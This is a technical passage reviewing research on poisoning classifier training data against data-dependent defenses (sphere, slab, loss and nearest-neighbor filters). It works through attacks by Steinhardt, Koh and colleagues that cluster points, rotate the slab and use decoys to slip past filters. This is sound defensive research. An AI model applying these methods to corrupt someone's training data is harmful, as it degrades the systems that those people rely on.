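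An attacker can sometimes shift the detector further by submitting all the poisoned points at once. With 0.6 poisoned points for each clean one, the detector with unlimited memory shifts by at most ln(1.6), or 0.47, radii when the points arrive one at a time, but by up to 0.6 radii when they arrive together. In the sequential attack, each early point has to fall inside a sphere that has barely moved, whereas points in a batch only have to fall inside the sphere in its final position.

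Kloft and Laskov also considered the honest points that a moving sphere leaves behind. If the detector stops learning from them, the poison makes up a larger share of what remains and the attack speeds up. They proposed switching off updates, and returning to a safe earlier state, once the false alarm rate exceeds a limit φ. The cap on the expected shift is then

(ν + φ(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − φ)).

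With 5% poison and φ = 0.025, this is 0.08 radii, compared with 0.053 if the detector never rejects honest traffic. This feedback affects a defender who filters the training set, recomputes the centroids from the remaining points and filters again, but not one who filters only once.

These attacks also worked on real traffic. Kloft and Laskov trained a detector on 250 web requests recorded at a research institute and tried to get 20 kinds of exploit past it. The attacker controlled all the new traffic, and each new point replaced its nearest neighbor in the training set. No exploit required the attacker to replace more than 35% of the training points.

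Poisoning can also affect a detector that estimates directions instead of a center. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) evaluated ways to poison a network monitor based on principal component analysis (PCA) and developed a defense. PCA finds the directions in which normal traffic varies most, and the monitor flags traffic that departs from them. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who injects noise, or "chaff", during training so that the monitor misses a later denial-of-service attack. The slab filter has a similar weakness because it too relies on a direction estimated from the data.

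In the 2017 problem, getting a point past the filter helps the attacker only if training on that point also raises the classifier's loss.

### The slab in one dimension

An invented example shows how the slab fails. The positive class centroid is at +1 on a line and the negative one is at −1, each class has half the clean data, and the slab threshold s is 1. All the poisoned points are labeled positive and sit at 1 − t, so t is their distance from the true positive centroid toward the negative class. For a model with a single weight of 1, the hinge loss on each poisoned point is t.

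The slab score is a point's distance from its own centroid multiplied by the gap between the two centroids. With the true centroids, the gap is 2 and the score is 2t, so the filter keeps poisoned points only up to t = 0.5.

Now let the defender estimate the centroids with ε = 0.3. The poison pulls the positive centroid to 1 − 0.375t. It is then 0.625t from its own centroid, and the gap has shrunk to 2 − 0.375t, so the score is

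0.625t × |2 − 0.375t|.

| t | Location of poison | Estimated positive centroid | Slab score | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 2 | −1 | 0.25 | 1.56 | No |
| 4.4 | −3.4 | −0.65 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 5.33 | −4.33 | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| 6.5 | −5.5 | −1.44 | 1.78 | No |

The score first reaches 1 at t = 0.98, nearly double the original limit. Part of the increase comes from the moving centroid, which alone would extend the limit by a factor of 1.6, as with the sphere. The rest comes from the smaller gap, which lowers every point's score. The slab originally kept positive points between 0.5 and 1.5, but with the poison at t = 0.98 it keeps those between 0.02 and about 1.24, so it also removes some honest data.

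The slab removes the poison when t is between 0.98 and 4.35, but the poison passes again from 4.35 to 6.04. In this second range, the poison has moved the positive centroid so close to the negative one that even a distant point gets a low score. At t = 5.33 the estimated centroids coincide, so every point scores zero and the slab removes nothing.

The sphere filter limits this collapse. For the estimated centroids to coincide, the poison must pull one of them across the whole distance D between the true centroids. The sphere caps the shift at εr/p, so full collapse needs

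r ≥ Dp/ε.

With equal classes, that is 1.67D at ε = 0.3 but 16.7D at ε = 0.03. If the classes have equal shares and radii, splitting the poison between them to pull their centroids toward each other doesn't lower the required radius, because the two shifts add up to the same total. An attacker can succeed with slightly less than a full collapse. In the example, the poison at t = 4.35 is 2.72 from its estimated centroid, so a sphere of radius 2.72 lets it through, whereas full collapse needs a radius of 3.33.

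This collapse also depends on the filter multiplying its score by the estimated gap and keeping its threshold constant while the gap shrinks. If the defender divided the score by the gap, so that it measured plain distance along the line, the limit in the example would be t = 0.8, with no second range further out. If the defender kept the original score but always discarded a fixed percentage of the points, the slab would always remove some points, although some of them might be honest.

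### How poison turns the slab

With more than one dimension, the attacker can also place poison off the line through the centroids, which works regardless of those details. Suppose the example has a vertical coordinate, with the true centroids at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Poison at (−1, 0) has t = 2 and fails the filter with a score of 1.56. Poison at (−1, 2) passes, although it is farther from its true centroid.

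The calculation takes three steps.

1. The estimated positive centroid moves 0.375 of the way from (1, 0) to (−1, 2), which puts it at (0.25, 0.75).
2. The line from the negative centroid to this new position has direction (1.25, 0.75). It slopes upward at about 31 degrees, so the slab has turned by the same angle.
3. The poison lies 1.25 to the left of its estimated centroid and 1.25 above it. Along the new line, the leftward part contributes −1.5625 to the score and the upward part contributes +0.9375. They add up to −0.625, and its size is below the threshold of 1.

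The true slab would ignore the vertical coordinate and give this point a score of 4. Once the slab has turned, the point's upward movement cancels part of its leftward movement. Dividing the score by the gap would not stop the attack either, because the gap is now 1.46 and the poison is 0.43 from its centroid along the line, still within the original half-width of 0.5.

The same cancellation appears in a general formula. Write d for x − μ, the poison's displacement from its true centroid. If all the poison is at x, its score under the refitted slab is

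(1 − α) |⟨d, μ − μ′⟩ + α‖d‖²|.

The first term inside the bars is the ordinary slab score without its absolute value, and it is negative when the poison lies toward the other class. The second term comes from the movement of the centroid. It is always positive and grows with the square of the poison's distance in any direction. An attacker can therefore choose how far to push the poison toward the other class and then add enough sideways displacement to bring the total back within the threshold.

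Turning the slab takes a smaller sphere than making the centroids coincide. To place poison at t = 2 in the example, the attacker needs a sphere radius of at least 1.58 at ε = 0.3, less than half of what full collapse requires. At ε = 0.03, the same displacement turns the slab much less, so the attacker needs a radius of 6.8, still far below the 33.3 needed for full collapse. In data with thousands of features, honest points vary in many directions unrelated to the classes. The sphere may then have to be wide compared with the distance between the centroids, and the attacker has many sideways directions to use.

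Moving the poison sideways also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because it helps the classifier tell the poison apart from clean data. The model θ = (1, 1) assigns the point (−1, 2) a score of 1, so it fits the poison with zero loss, and it also fits clean points located exactly at the two true centroids. Fitting the poison becomes harder if clean data vary a lot in the vertical direction or if a limit on the length of θ rules this model out. Finding the maximum possible damage therefore requires searching over the filter's movement and the classifier's loss together.

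### Why the duality argument no longer works

An attacker who moves second against a fixed filter can find the single worst feasible point and submit copies of it. Refitting the filter to the poisoned data makes each poisoned point's feasibility depend on the others, so the attacker has to choose all εn points jointly.

Steinhardt and colleagues simplify the choice by treating the poison as a probability distribution π over locations and labels. A distribution can put any share of the poison at a location, even one that does not correspond to a whole number of points. The condition is that every location in π must pass the filter fitted to the clean data and π together. For a given model θ, the new version of the bound is

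Ũ(θ) = L(θ; D_c)/n + ε × max over permitted π of the average loss under π.

For attacks in which all the poison passes the filter, M is still at most Ũ(θ) for every model, because the attacker still benefits from moving second. But the proof of the other half of Proposition 1, that an actual attack comes close to the bound, may no longer hold. It pools the worst points from every round of Algorithm 1 into one poisoned set. This works only if a mixture of permitted attacks is also permitted, which is not guaranteed when the filter is refitted.

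The one-dimensional slab provides a counterexample. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can put all the poison at −4, where its score is 0.39, or all of it at +1, the true positive centroid, where its score is zero. If the attacker instead puts half at each point, the estimated positive centroid is at 0.06 and the gap between the centroids is 1.06. The points at −4 then have a score of about 4.3, and the filter removes them. They passed before only because all the poison was at −4 and pulled the centroid toward them.

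The set of permitted distributions is not convex, so the upper and lower bounds are no longer guaranteed to meet. Steinhardt and colleagues work around this by keeping the rounds of the algorithm separate. Each round gives a distribution and a value of Ũ. They draw εn points from each distribution to form a candidate attack and keep the best one. They report that the bounds and attacks are often good in practice, but the gap between them is not guaranteed to be small.

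### Four points and a 7×7 matrix

Each round still requires finding the worst permitted distribution for the current model, which is hard in general. Steinhardt and colleagues reduce this problem to a manageable size for a two-class support vector machine with a sphere-and-slab filter.

The reduction takes two poisoned points with the same label and positive hinge loss and replaces them with two copies of their midpoint. This leaves the class centroid unchanged, and therefore the filter too. The midpoint passes the filter because the sphere and slab are both convex once the centroids are given. The total loss also stays the same because hinge loss is linear wherever it is positive. If the two points have different weights, their weighted average works the same way.

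The same replacement works for two points that both have zero loss. Repeating it leaves at most one location with positive loss and one with zero loss in each class, so at most four locations in all. A poisoned point with zero loss can help the attacker by pulling a centroid to a position where the filter admits more harmful points. If the filter were fixed, the attacker would have no reason to use a zero-loss point when a point with positive loss was available.

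Next, the method replaces the individual features with inner products. The hinge loss, the sphere condition and the slab condition depend only on the inner products among seven vectors, namely the four poisoned locations, the two clean centroids and the model's weights θ. These inner products form a 7×7 Gram matrix with 28 distinct entries. Six involve only the clean centroids and θ, so they are already known. The other 22 are unknown, whether the data have 784 features or 2,048.

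If the attacker has decided how much poison goes to each of the four locations, every condition is linear in the matrix's entries. The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, which means its entries could be the inner products of actual vectors. Finding the entries that give the highest loss under these conditions is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve. A further calculation turns the solved matrix back into four poisoned points with the right number of features.

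The shares of poison at the four locations still have to be chosen. They add up to 1, so choosing three determines the fourth. Steinhardt and colleagues sample many combinations at random, solve the program for each, and keep the result with the highest loss.

This last step makes the computed "upper bound" an estimate, unlike the bound for fixed filters. Ũ(θ) is defined by the most damaging combination of shares, which random sampling may miss. The computed value can then be lower than the true one, so it may not be a valid upper bound. The error may well be small, since sampling only three numbers densely is not hard.

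The appendix's formula for the refitted centroids contains an error that matters when implementing the method. It adds the four shares directly to the class proportions without first multiplying each share by ε, so it moves the centroids as though there were as many poisoned points as clean ones.

### Results on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish

At ε = 0.3, attacks found in this way did severe damage to both image datasets.

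| Dataset | Test hinge loss without poison | With poison | Test error without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1% | 22% |

The poisoned MNIST-1-7 classifier's 40% error was not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. With the true centroids, the same type of filter had a certified error bound of 7% at this poison fraction. The 40% error does not contradict that bound, which does not apply to estimated centroids.

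Steinhardt and colleagues plot an attack on MNIST-1-7 that placed almost all its poison at one location, well outside the original feasible set. The poison shifts the estimated centroid of its class and rotates the slab, which allows the poison to lie far beyond the centroid of the other class. The sphere did not exclude it either. For poison concentrated in one of two equally common classes, the earlier calculation gives a sphere that extends to 1.6 times its original radius in the direction of the poison.

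Small amounts of poison had much less effect. For ε up to 0.05, Steinhardt and colleagues found that the training loss on MNIST-1-7 could reach at most 0.12, and they reported qualitatively similar results on Dogfish. They concluded that both datasets remain safe at these poison fractions. This fits the algebra, since at ε = 0.05 the sphere extends by only 10% and full collapse would need a radius ten times the distance between the centroids.

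The evidence for safety at 5% poison is nevertheless weaker than the evidence for danger at 30%. The 40% error comes from training a classifier on a poisoned dataset, so it stands whether or not the upper bound is accurate. The assurance at low ε depends on the sampled bound, which doesn't cover attacks that use some points as decoys. The bound is also fairly loose. A loss of 0.12 limits the error to 12%, which is higher than the 7% certified for the oracle filter with six times as much poison.

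Steinhardt and colleagues warn of "significant danger" in data-dependent filters and suggest that they are both more vulnerable and harder to analyze. The experiments support this warning for a sphere-and-slab filter that estimates centers with ordinary averages and uses constant thresholds. Other ways of estimating a center respond differently to poison, and some limit how far any small group of points can move it.

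### Refitting the filter during an attack

The semidefinite program optimizes the poisoned points and the resulting centroids together. An attacker could instead alternate between improving the poison with the filter held fixed and refitting the filter.

In the one-dimensional slab, an attacker who alternates between moving the poison and refitting the filter can miss the most harmful positions. Suppose the attacker starts with the clean filter and moves all the poison to its limit, t = 0.5. Refitting the filter raises the limit to 0.74, and the attacker moves the poison there. The next limits are 0.86 and 0.92, and they approach 0.98 but never exceed it. Poison between 4.35 and 6.04 would also pass a filter fitted to data that includes it, and would do far more harm, but the attacker can't reach that range when each step must satisfy the current filter. A joint search over the poison and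 the filter can find it directly.

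## How clustered poisoned points pass filters they barely move

With 3% poison, an attacker can shift the centroid of a common class by only about 6% of the sphere's radius, so filters built on centroids barely move. Koh and colleagues still did a lot of damage at this level by packing the poison into a few tight clusters, at positions that the sphere and slab filters already allowed. Their strongest attacks raised the test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, whichever of five filters the defender used. The paper first appeared in 2018, and a few of its figures changed in the 2021 journal version.

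### Three more filters

The paper tests three filters besides the sphere and slab filters. All five score every point and discard the highest-scoring points in each class. The defender fits all of them to the clean and poisoned data together.

- **Nearest-neighbor filter.** The score is the distance from a point to its fifth-nearest neighbor in the submitted data.
- **Loss filter.** The defender first trains a model on everything submitted. A point's score is its loss under that model.
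- **Singular-value filter.** The defender uses singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA, to find the few directions that account for more than 95% of the data's total squared length. The score is the length of whatever part of a point lies outside those directions.

A tight cluster always passes the nearest-neighbor filter. If the attacker submits six copies of a point, each copy's fifth-nearest neighbor is at distance zero, no matter how far the copies are from the rest of the data.

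Clustering also helps an attacker evade the loss filter, though less reliably. A single mislabeled point with a loss of 2 adds only 2 to the total training loss, and the best model may misclassify it. On Enron, 3% poison means 124 points. If they are all in one place with a loss of 2 each, they add 248, and any change in the weights that fits one of them fits them all. The trained model is therefore more likely to fit the cluster, which gives its points low scores.

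The singular-value filter has a similar weakness. Suppose a poisoned point extends 3 units in a direction where honest data have little spread. One such point adds 9 to the total squared length in that direction, but 124 copies add 1,116. The filter is then more likely to treat that direction as normal.

The sphere and slab filters don't have this weakness. A hundred copies of a point are about as far from the centroid as one copy would be, because the copies shift the centroid only slightly. Koh and colleagues get past these two filters by treating the sphere and slab conditions as constraints on the attack and searching for the most harmful points that satisfy them. The attack succeeds if poisoned points can do harm from within the region that clean data occupy.

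### Two locations are enough

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an attacker can do as much damage with clustered points as by spreading the same number across the feasible set. Suppose the defender uses a fixed filter whose feasible set is convex for each class, and then trains a two-class support vector machine or a logistic regression. If some set of feasible poisoned points leads the defender to a particular model, the attacker can get the same model with no more points, placed at only two locations, one for each label.

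The proof uses the gradient of each point's loss, which describes how that loss changes as the weights change. Training also penalizes long weight vectors, and this penalty, called regularization, guarantees a single best model. At that model, the gradients of the clean points, the poisoned points and the penalty add up to zero. The poison therefore affects the model only through the sum of its gradients, and any other poisoned set with the same sum there produces the same model.

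For hinge loss, a point with positive loss has the gradient −yx, and a point with a margin above 1 has a gradient of zero. Suppose the final weights are (1, 0) and the attacker has submitted three points labeled positive, at (0.5, 1), (−0.5, 3) and (2, 5). Their margins are 0.5, −0.5 and 2. The third point has no effect, so the attacker can drop it. The gradients of the first two add up to (0, −4). The attacker can replace them with two copies of their average, (0, 2), whose gradients have the same sum. The average is feasible because the feasible set is convex.

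The general proof uses the set of all gradients that feasible points of one label can have at the final model, each scaled by any factor from zero to one. Scaling a gradient down corresponds to using fewer copies of the point. For the hinge and logistic losses, this set is convex, so any average of gradients from one label is also in the set and can be supplied by a single location. With two labels, the attacker needs at most two locations. The theorem allows fractional copies, such as 61.5 points in one place, but rounding to a whole number changes little.

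If the filter is refitted to the poisoned data, an attacker may need to place points at up to four locations, because even points with zero loss can help the attack by pulling a class centroid. A support vector machine with k classes can require up to k(k − 1) locations, or 90 for the ten digits.

### Merging points when the filter can move

The theorem assumes a fixed filter, so it does not strictly apply to any of the five filters, which are all fitted to the data. Merging the poison into two clusters changes that data and so can change the filter. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the filter will tend to change in the attacker's favor, so a merged attack will probably pass if the original did.

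This reply is strongest for the loss filter. By the theorem, the merged attack produces the same trained model as the original, so the filter computes losses with the same model. Under hinge loss, the merged point's loss is the average loss of the points it replaces, so it is no higher than the largest of their losses. For the sphere and slab filters, merging points that have positive loss leaves the centroid in place, and dropping those with zero loss can move it only slightly at ε = 0.03. For all three filters, the threshold may still shift a little, because the defender sets it to discard a certain percentage of the data.

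Merged points are less certain to pass the singular-value filter. Averaging several points can cancel much of their length in an unusual direction. The filter may then stop counting that direction as normal, and any length left there would count against the merged point. The experiments are better evidence here than the theorem because they fit each filter to data that already include the clusters.

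### Deleting duplicates

According to the paper, the attacker can get around a defense that deletes repeated points by adding a little random noise to each copy. The copies then differ, but they are still much closer to one another than honest points usually are, so they still pass the nearest-neighbor filter.

Clustering poisoned points works better for images than for text. The smallest possible change to an email is one word, and random rounding turns a single fractional point into many different documents, which can be far apart in thousands of dimensions. To bring them closer, the researchers submit two or three exact copies of each rounded document. A defender who deleted exact duplicates would remove half or two thirds of this poison. The attacker could avoid this by changing a word in each copy, which would spread the points out somewhat, but the paper doesn't test this.

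### What the three attacks optimize

All three attacks look for feasible poisoned points that give the defender's trained model a high test loss. This is the bilevel problem that the 2017 paper replaced with an easier one. To make the bilevel problem manageable, Koh and colleagues assume that the defender discards no clean points. They also fit the sphere and slab to the clean data alone during the search, which is reasonable when the centroids barely move.

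**The influence attack** moves the poisoned points directly toward higher test loss. At each step it estimates how the test loss would change if a poisoned point x moved slightly. The estimate is

−gᵀ H⁻¹ (∂²ℓ/∂θ ∂x).

The last factor measures how moving the point changes the gradient of its own loss. Multiplying by −H⁻¹, where H describes the curvature of the training loss, converts this into a change in the trained weights. The vector g then gives the effect of that change on the test loss. The attack moves each point in the direction that raises the test loss. If the point leaves the feasible set, the attack returns it to the nearest feasible position. Because of the two-point theorem, the attack needs to track only two points instead of hundreds. It is still slow, and it can get stuck at positions that no small move improves.

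**The KKT attack** avoids this search by choosing the model first. The attacker looks for "decoy parameters", weights that do badly on test data but fairly well on clean training data. To find them, the attacker takes test examples on which a model trained on clean data has a high loss, flips their labels, adds copies of them to the training set, and trains a model on the result. Repeating this with different settings gave 48 candidates for Enron and 18 for IMDB.

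For each candidate set of decoy weights, the attacker looks for poison that would lead the defender to learn them. The attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which here require all the gradients to add up to zero at the trained model. Suppose the clean data and the penalty together have a gradient of (0.03, −0.06) at the decoy weights, and all the poison has a positive label. At ε = 0.03, poison at x contributes −0.03x, so the attacker needs x = (1, −2). If the filter excludes that position, the attacker uses the feasible one that brings the sum closest to zero. For a support vector machine, this is a convex problem once the attacker has decided how to divide the poison between the labels, and the researchers tried seven divisions. Attacks that aimed for a very harmful decoy and missed sometimes worked better than attacks that reached a milder one.

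**The min-max attack** improves on Algorithm 1 from 2017, which repeatedly adds the feasible point with the highest loss. At small ε, the trained model may never fit such points, so their loss stays high and a loss filter can remove them. Even without a filter, they may do little harm. The min-max attack adds only points whose loss under the decoy weights is at most 0.25, and among these it picks the one with the highest loss under the current model. This pushes training toward the decoy, where the poison has low loss.

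The researchers also found a better way to handle whole-number features. The newer attacks constrain the average squared distance from the centroid after rounding, whereas the 2017 method searched within a tighter radius to allow for random rounding. The new constraint also favors features already close to whole numbers, which rounding changes less.

### Testing one filter at a time

In the experiments, the attacker could add up to 3% poison. The defender fitted one of the five filters to all the submitted data, discarded the 5% of each class with the highest scores, and trained a linear classifier on the rest. The researchers ran every attack against each filter separately and scored it by the lowest test error it caused across the five. An attack that defeated four filters but failed against the fifth would get a poor score. This score suits an attacker who doesn't know which filter the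 defender will use, but it doesn't cover a defender who uses all five together.

Removing only 5% of each class also limits how much poison any filter can remove. Only 30% of Enron's training emails are spam, and the influence attack puts more of its poison in this rarer class. With 70% of the poison labeled as spam, poisoned points make up about 6.5% of that class. Even a filter that ranked every poisoned point as more suspicious than every honest one would leave nearly a quarter of them in place. A stricter threshold would remove more poisoned points, but also more honest ones.

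The results on Enron are as follows.

| Attack | Test error at ε = 0.03 | Test error if the attacker lacks the test data | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 16.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes |

The KKT attack was by far the fastest, even though only the influence attack used a graphics processor. The min-max attack's 28 minutes covers only its first decoy, which already gave an error of 23%. IMDB was too large for the influence attack, but the other two succeeded there. Koh and colleagues report errors of 27.8% for KKT and 29.2% for min-max in the 2018 version.

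That version gave 21% for the influence attack on Enron because the filter was refitted during the attack. The journal's main comparison keeps the filter fixed, which gives the 18.3% in the table. A caption in the 2018 version gives 23%, and the journal's appendix still uses that figure.

Two comparisons on Enron separate the effects of clustering and decoys. An older form of the influence attack moves each poisoned point separately, so the points end up scattered. The loss and singular-value filters removed many of them and limited the error to 11% (10% in the 2018 version), even though the attack also satisfied the sphere and slab constraints. The older min-max attack naturally produced fairly tight clusters, but its points had high loss, and the loss filter limited the error to 10%. That attack already used the new rounding method and repeated documents, and it did worse without them.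 Clustering therefore isn't always enough to defeat the loss filter, and the min-max attack got past it only with the decoy constraint.

The researchers let an attacker add test emails with their labels reversed but their features unchanged, chosen to do the most harm while passing the sphere filter. This raised the error by only about 2 percentage points, so most of the damage in the stronger attacks comes from control over the features.

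The attacks did less damage on the image datasets. The influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and hardly changed it on MNIST-1-7. The full set of ten MNIST digits was more vulnerable. The min-max attack raised its error from 7.5% to 13.7% under the loss filter and to 15.2% under the sphere filter.

### Attackers who know less

The attacker in these experiments knows the exact test examples, which is unrealistic for someone who wants to raise errors in general. The journal version adds an experiment in which the attacker sees only the clean training data and uses it in place of the test set. As the table shows, all three attacks weakened, the influence attack the most. The influence attack optimizes the test loss directly, so it is more likely to exploit peculiarities of the test examples. The min-max attack still raised the error from 3% to 19%, so most of its effect does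 not depend on seeing the test set.

The attacker may also not know how strongly the defender regularizes the model. On Enron, stronger regularization generally made the attacks more harmful when the defender used the sphere filter, even though regularization limits how much a single point can change the weights. Koh and colleagues explain that a heavily regularized model can't fit both the clean data and the poison well, so it does worse on the clean data. When the defender used a tenth of the regularization the attacker expected, the error caused by the influence attack fell below 10%, but the min-max attack still caused 22% error.

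Weaker regularization can also make attacks more harmful, however. The paper cites 2019 work in which Demontis and colleagues found this effect in image classifiers with no filter. Those classifiers had few training examples relative to their number of features, so overfitting may have played a larger part.

Two further tests changed the training method. In the first, the defender made a single pass through the data instead of training until the loss reached its minimum. In the second, the defender used logistic loss while the attacker had planned for hinge loss. The attacks stayed effective against four of the filters, but the loss filter reduced the damage considerably. Its scores depend on the model the defender trains, so points designed to have low loss under one model may have high loss under another. The researchers recommend that attackers leave a larger safety margin on loss, but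 they don't report how much damage an attack with that margin would do.

### How the attacks fit the 2017 bounds

These results do not contradict the 2017 bounds, which were too high to certify any useful protection for Enron and IMDB, the datasets on which the attacks work best. On IMDB, the earlier attack had already reached 23% error against an oracle filter, and the newer attacks reached 29% at the same poison fraction against filters fitted to poisoned data.

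The influence attack hardly affected MNIST-1-7, which did have a useful bound. Error on Dogfish reached 8%, which is closer to the certified limit of 10% but still below it. That is twice the highest error that any attack reached in the 2017 oracle experiments, even though those allowed ten times as much poison.

The comparison is loose because the two papers tested different defenses. The 2017 certificate covers an oracle filter that combines the sphere and the slab, and in that paper's illustration each filter rejects 30% of honest examples. The later experiments use one filter at a time and discard 5%, which leaves the attacker a larger feasible set. The attacker also targets 600 known test images, whereas the bound assumes that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on fresh data. An error below 10% therefore does little to confirm the certificate, and a higher error would not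 have refuted it.

The certificate also does not cover the loss, singular-value and nearest-neighbor filters, which the 2017 paper did not analyze. Koh and colleagues leave open whether the method could include the loss filter and whether decoy parameters could tighten its upper bounds.

### Which datasets are vulnerable

Attack success varies more between datasets than between attacks. Suya and colleagues ran the three attacks above and a fourth, which also steers the defender toward a chosen model, against classifiers with no filter. On most datasets the four did about equally well. Some datasets may be inherently hard to poison, or stronger attacks may exist than these four. To find out which, the researchers worked out the best possible attack in a case simple enough to solve exactly.

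In this case each example is a single number. The two classes are equally common and follow bell curves with the same spread. The classifier chooses a cutoff and a weight of +1 or −1, which determines which side of the cutoff is positive. The attacker can place poison anywhere between −u and u. The best attack uses at most two locations, with positive labels at −u and negative labels at u. This agrees with the two-point theorem and gives the exact positions.

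Suppose the classes have means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The clean classifier has an error of 2.3% and an average hinge loss of about 0.2. If the weight changes sign, the classifier calls the wrong side positive, and its loss on clean data rises to about 2. Poison at the two ends of the range has a loss of 1 + u under the correct classifier and zero under the reversed one. Training therefore chooses the reversed classifier once

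ε(1 + u) > 1.8.

At ε = 0.03, this requires placing poisoned points about 59 units from zero, and the error then jumps to 97.7%. If the attacker can't place points that far out, the best remaining attack only shifts the cutoff, which raises the error by about 0.03 percentage points. At ε = 0.3, the points need to be only 5 units from zero.

Real classifiers can change their weights gradually, so they don't have such a sharp threshold. But the example shows why a filter can be very effective on one dataset and nearly useless on another. When the classes are far apart and tightly grouped, reversing the classifier greatly increases its loss on clean data, and a filter that limits u can exclude the poison needed to offset that increase. When the classes overlap, the increase is small, and poison within the permitted range can offset it.

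Koh and colleagues had guessed that Enron and IMDB were vulnerable because they have many features and their classes are hard to separate with a linear model. But Suya and colleagues found two exceptions showing that a dataset's error rate before an attack is not a reliable sign of its vulnerability. They removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary, which cut the error without poison from 2.9% to 0.2%, but adding 3% poison still raised it by 33 percentage points. On Adult, a census dataset with an error of 21.5% before an attack, the same amount of poison raised the error by only 3.2 points.

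Adult fits the theory only after an adjustment. The researchers measured the distance between classes and the spread within them using only the test points that a clean model classifies correctly, and by that measure Adult's classes are well separated. The adjustment is reasonable, since an attack can't add errors on points the model already gets wrong, but it makes Adult a weaker independent test of the theory. In a preliminary experiment on MNIST-1-7, the researchers varied the distance and the spread one at a time, and vulnerability changed gradually with each. This is better evidence of a causal link than a comparison across datasets.

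They also criticize the experiments of both Steinhardt and colleagues and Koh and colleagues for using some invalid poisoned points. This objection can be made to the Dogfish attack because the attacker could choose combinations of features that may not correspond to any photograph. But Suya and colleagues raised the Dogfish error by a similar amount without a filter and with their own limits on the poisoned points, so the dataset's moderate vulnerability does not seem to depend on invalid points.

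### Neural networks and their features

There is much less evidence on models that are neural networks throughout. The influence attack needs only gradients, so an attacker can run it on a network, but Koh and colleagues did not test whether it stays effective. The two-point theorem doesn't carry over, because its proof relies on convexity. Clusters whose gradients have the right sum at one model may lead a network's training to a different model. Suya and colleagues report that in preliminary tests on neural networks, the same properties of the data correlated with vulnerability across datasets when the models were similar.

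The results apply more directly when a developer trains a linear classifier on features from an existing network, as in Dogfish. Suya and colleagues tested this with photographs of trucks and ships from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. They took features from LeNet, a small older network, and ResNet18, a deeper one, at several stages of training. The attacker had to keep every feature within the range found in clean data. Deeper and better-trained networks separated the two classes more clearly, and linear classifiers built on their features were harder to poison. The increase in error had a correlation of −0.98 with each of the two separation ratios.

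This experiment covers only one pair of classes and assumes that the attacker has not poisoned the network that supplies the features. The networks were also trained on trucks and ships, which might have made the separation unusually good, but the researchers reached similar conclusions with networks trained on neither class.

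## Where the certificate relied on clean data

The certified limits of 7% error on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish depend on facts about the clean data that the attacker cannot change. Steinhardt and colleagues used such facts to set the class centroids, the slab's direction, the thresholds and the strength of regularization, and they needed the clean dataset to compute the bound. They also fixed the poison fraction in advance. A deployed defender has to replace almost all of these inputs, usually with estimates from data that may contain poison. The last column of the table draws on the attacks in the 2017 paper and on those Koh and colleagues published in 2021.

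| What the certificate uses | Does a deployed defender have it? | Usual replacement | Evidence about the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class centroids | No | Averages of the submitted data | 2017 attacks up to ε = 0.3; 2021 attacks up to ε = 0.03 |
| True slab direction | No | Line between the estimated centroids | The same attacks, which affect centroids and direction together |
| Thresholds set independently of the poison | No | Discarding a set percentage of the submitted data | 2021 attacks only; the 2017 attacks left the thresholds constant |
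| Regularization strength suited to clean data | Can choose any strength, but cannot tune it on clean data | Tuning on the submitted data | No direct test; the 2021 paper varies the strength |
| The clean dataset | No | Public benchmark datasets | Results that differ widely between benchmarks |
| The poison fraction | No | A guess | Tests of a different filter, for regression |

### Centroids and direction

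Nobody knows the average of every handwritten 7, so even an "oracle" filter in an experiment has to use the average of some clean examples. MNIST-1-7 has about 6,500 examples per class, and an average of that many independent examples typically misses the true centroid by about 1/80 of the distance between a typical example and the centroid. On Dogfish, with about 900 images per class, the error is about 1/30 of that distance. Poison at ε = 0.03 can move a centroid by 6% of the sphere's radius, which is several times the ordinary error on MNIST-1-7 and nearly twice that on Dogfish. The oracle's advantage therefore comes much more from the attacker having no influence over its average than from perfect accuracy.

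The slab's direction depends on both centroids, so an error in either one makes the direction wrong too. Steinhardt and colleagues replaced the centroids and the direction together, so their results don't show how much damage each change caused. Koh and colleagues tested the sphere filter alone, which needs no direction, but only with up to 3% poison. They also point out that, for linear models, their loss filter resembles a slab filter whose direction is learned in training. The problem remains, because the defender trains that model on the submitted data.

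A reviewer of Steinhardt and colleagues' 2017 paper asked whether an oracle that knows the true means could also use the covariance, or other statistics, to build a better filter. The oracle that failed on IMDB used only a sphere and a slab, so its failure doesn't show that every filter built from clean statistics would fail. A filter that also knew how clean reviews vary in each direction might have rejected some of the same poison. The paper suggests that future work could filter text with a language model.

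### A threshold set by percentage

In the 2017 analysis of fitted filters, the defender recomputes the centroids but keeps the original thresholds, and so still has some information about the clean data. Koh and colleagues' defender has no such information and discards the 5% of each class with the highest scores.

Suppose each class has 1,000 honest examples. At ε = 0.03, the attacker adds 60 points, all labeled positive. The positive class now has 1,060 examples, 5.7% of them poisoned. The 5% rule discards 53 examples, so at least 7 poisoned points remain however well the filter ranks them.

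The attacker can also use the rule to move the threshold. In the simple case where the defender's sphere filter uses the true centroid, only the radius depends on the submitted data. The attacker places some of the 60 points very far away as decoys for the filter to discard. For each decoy it discards, the filter keeps an honest example that it would otherwise have discarded, so the radius grows.

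| Decoys | Honest examples discarded | Share of honest examples inside the radius | Poisoned points that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 94.7% | 60 |
| 30 | 23 | 97.7% | 30 |
| 53 | 0 | 100% | 7 |

With 53 decoys, the attacker can place the decoys as far away as they like and the other 7 points at any smaller distance, so the filter does not limit the loss of the remaining points. Hinge loss grows with distance, so a few extreme points may do more harm than 60 moderate ones.

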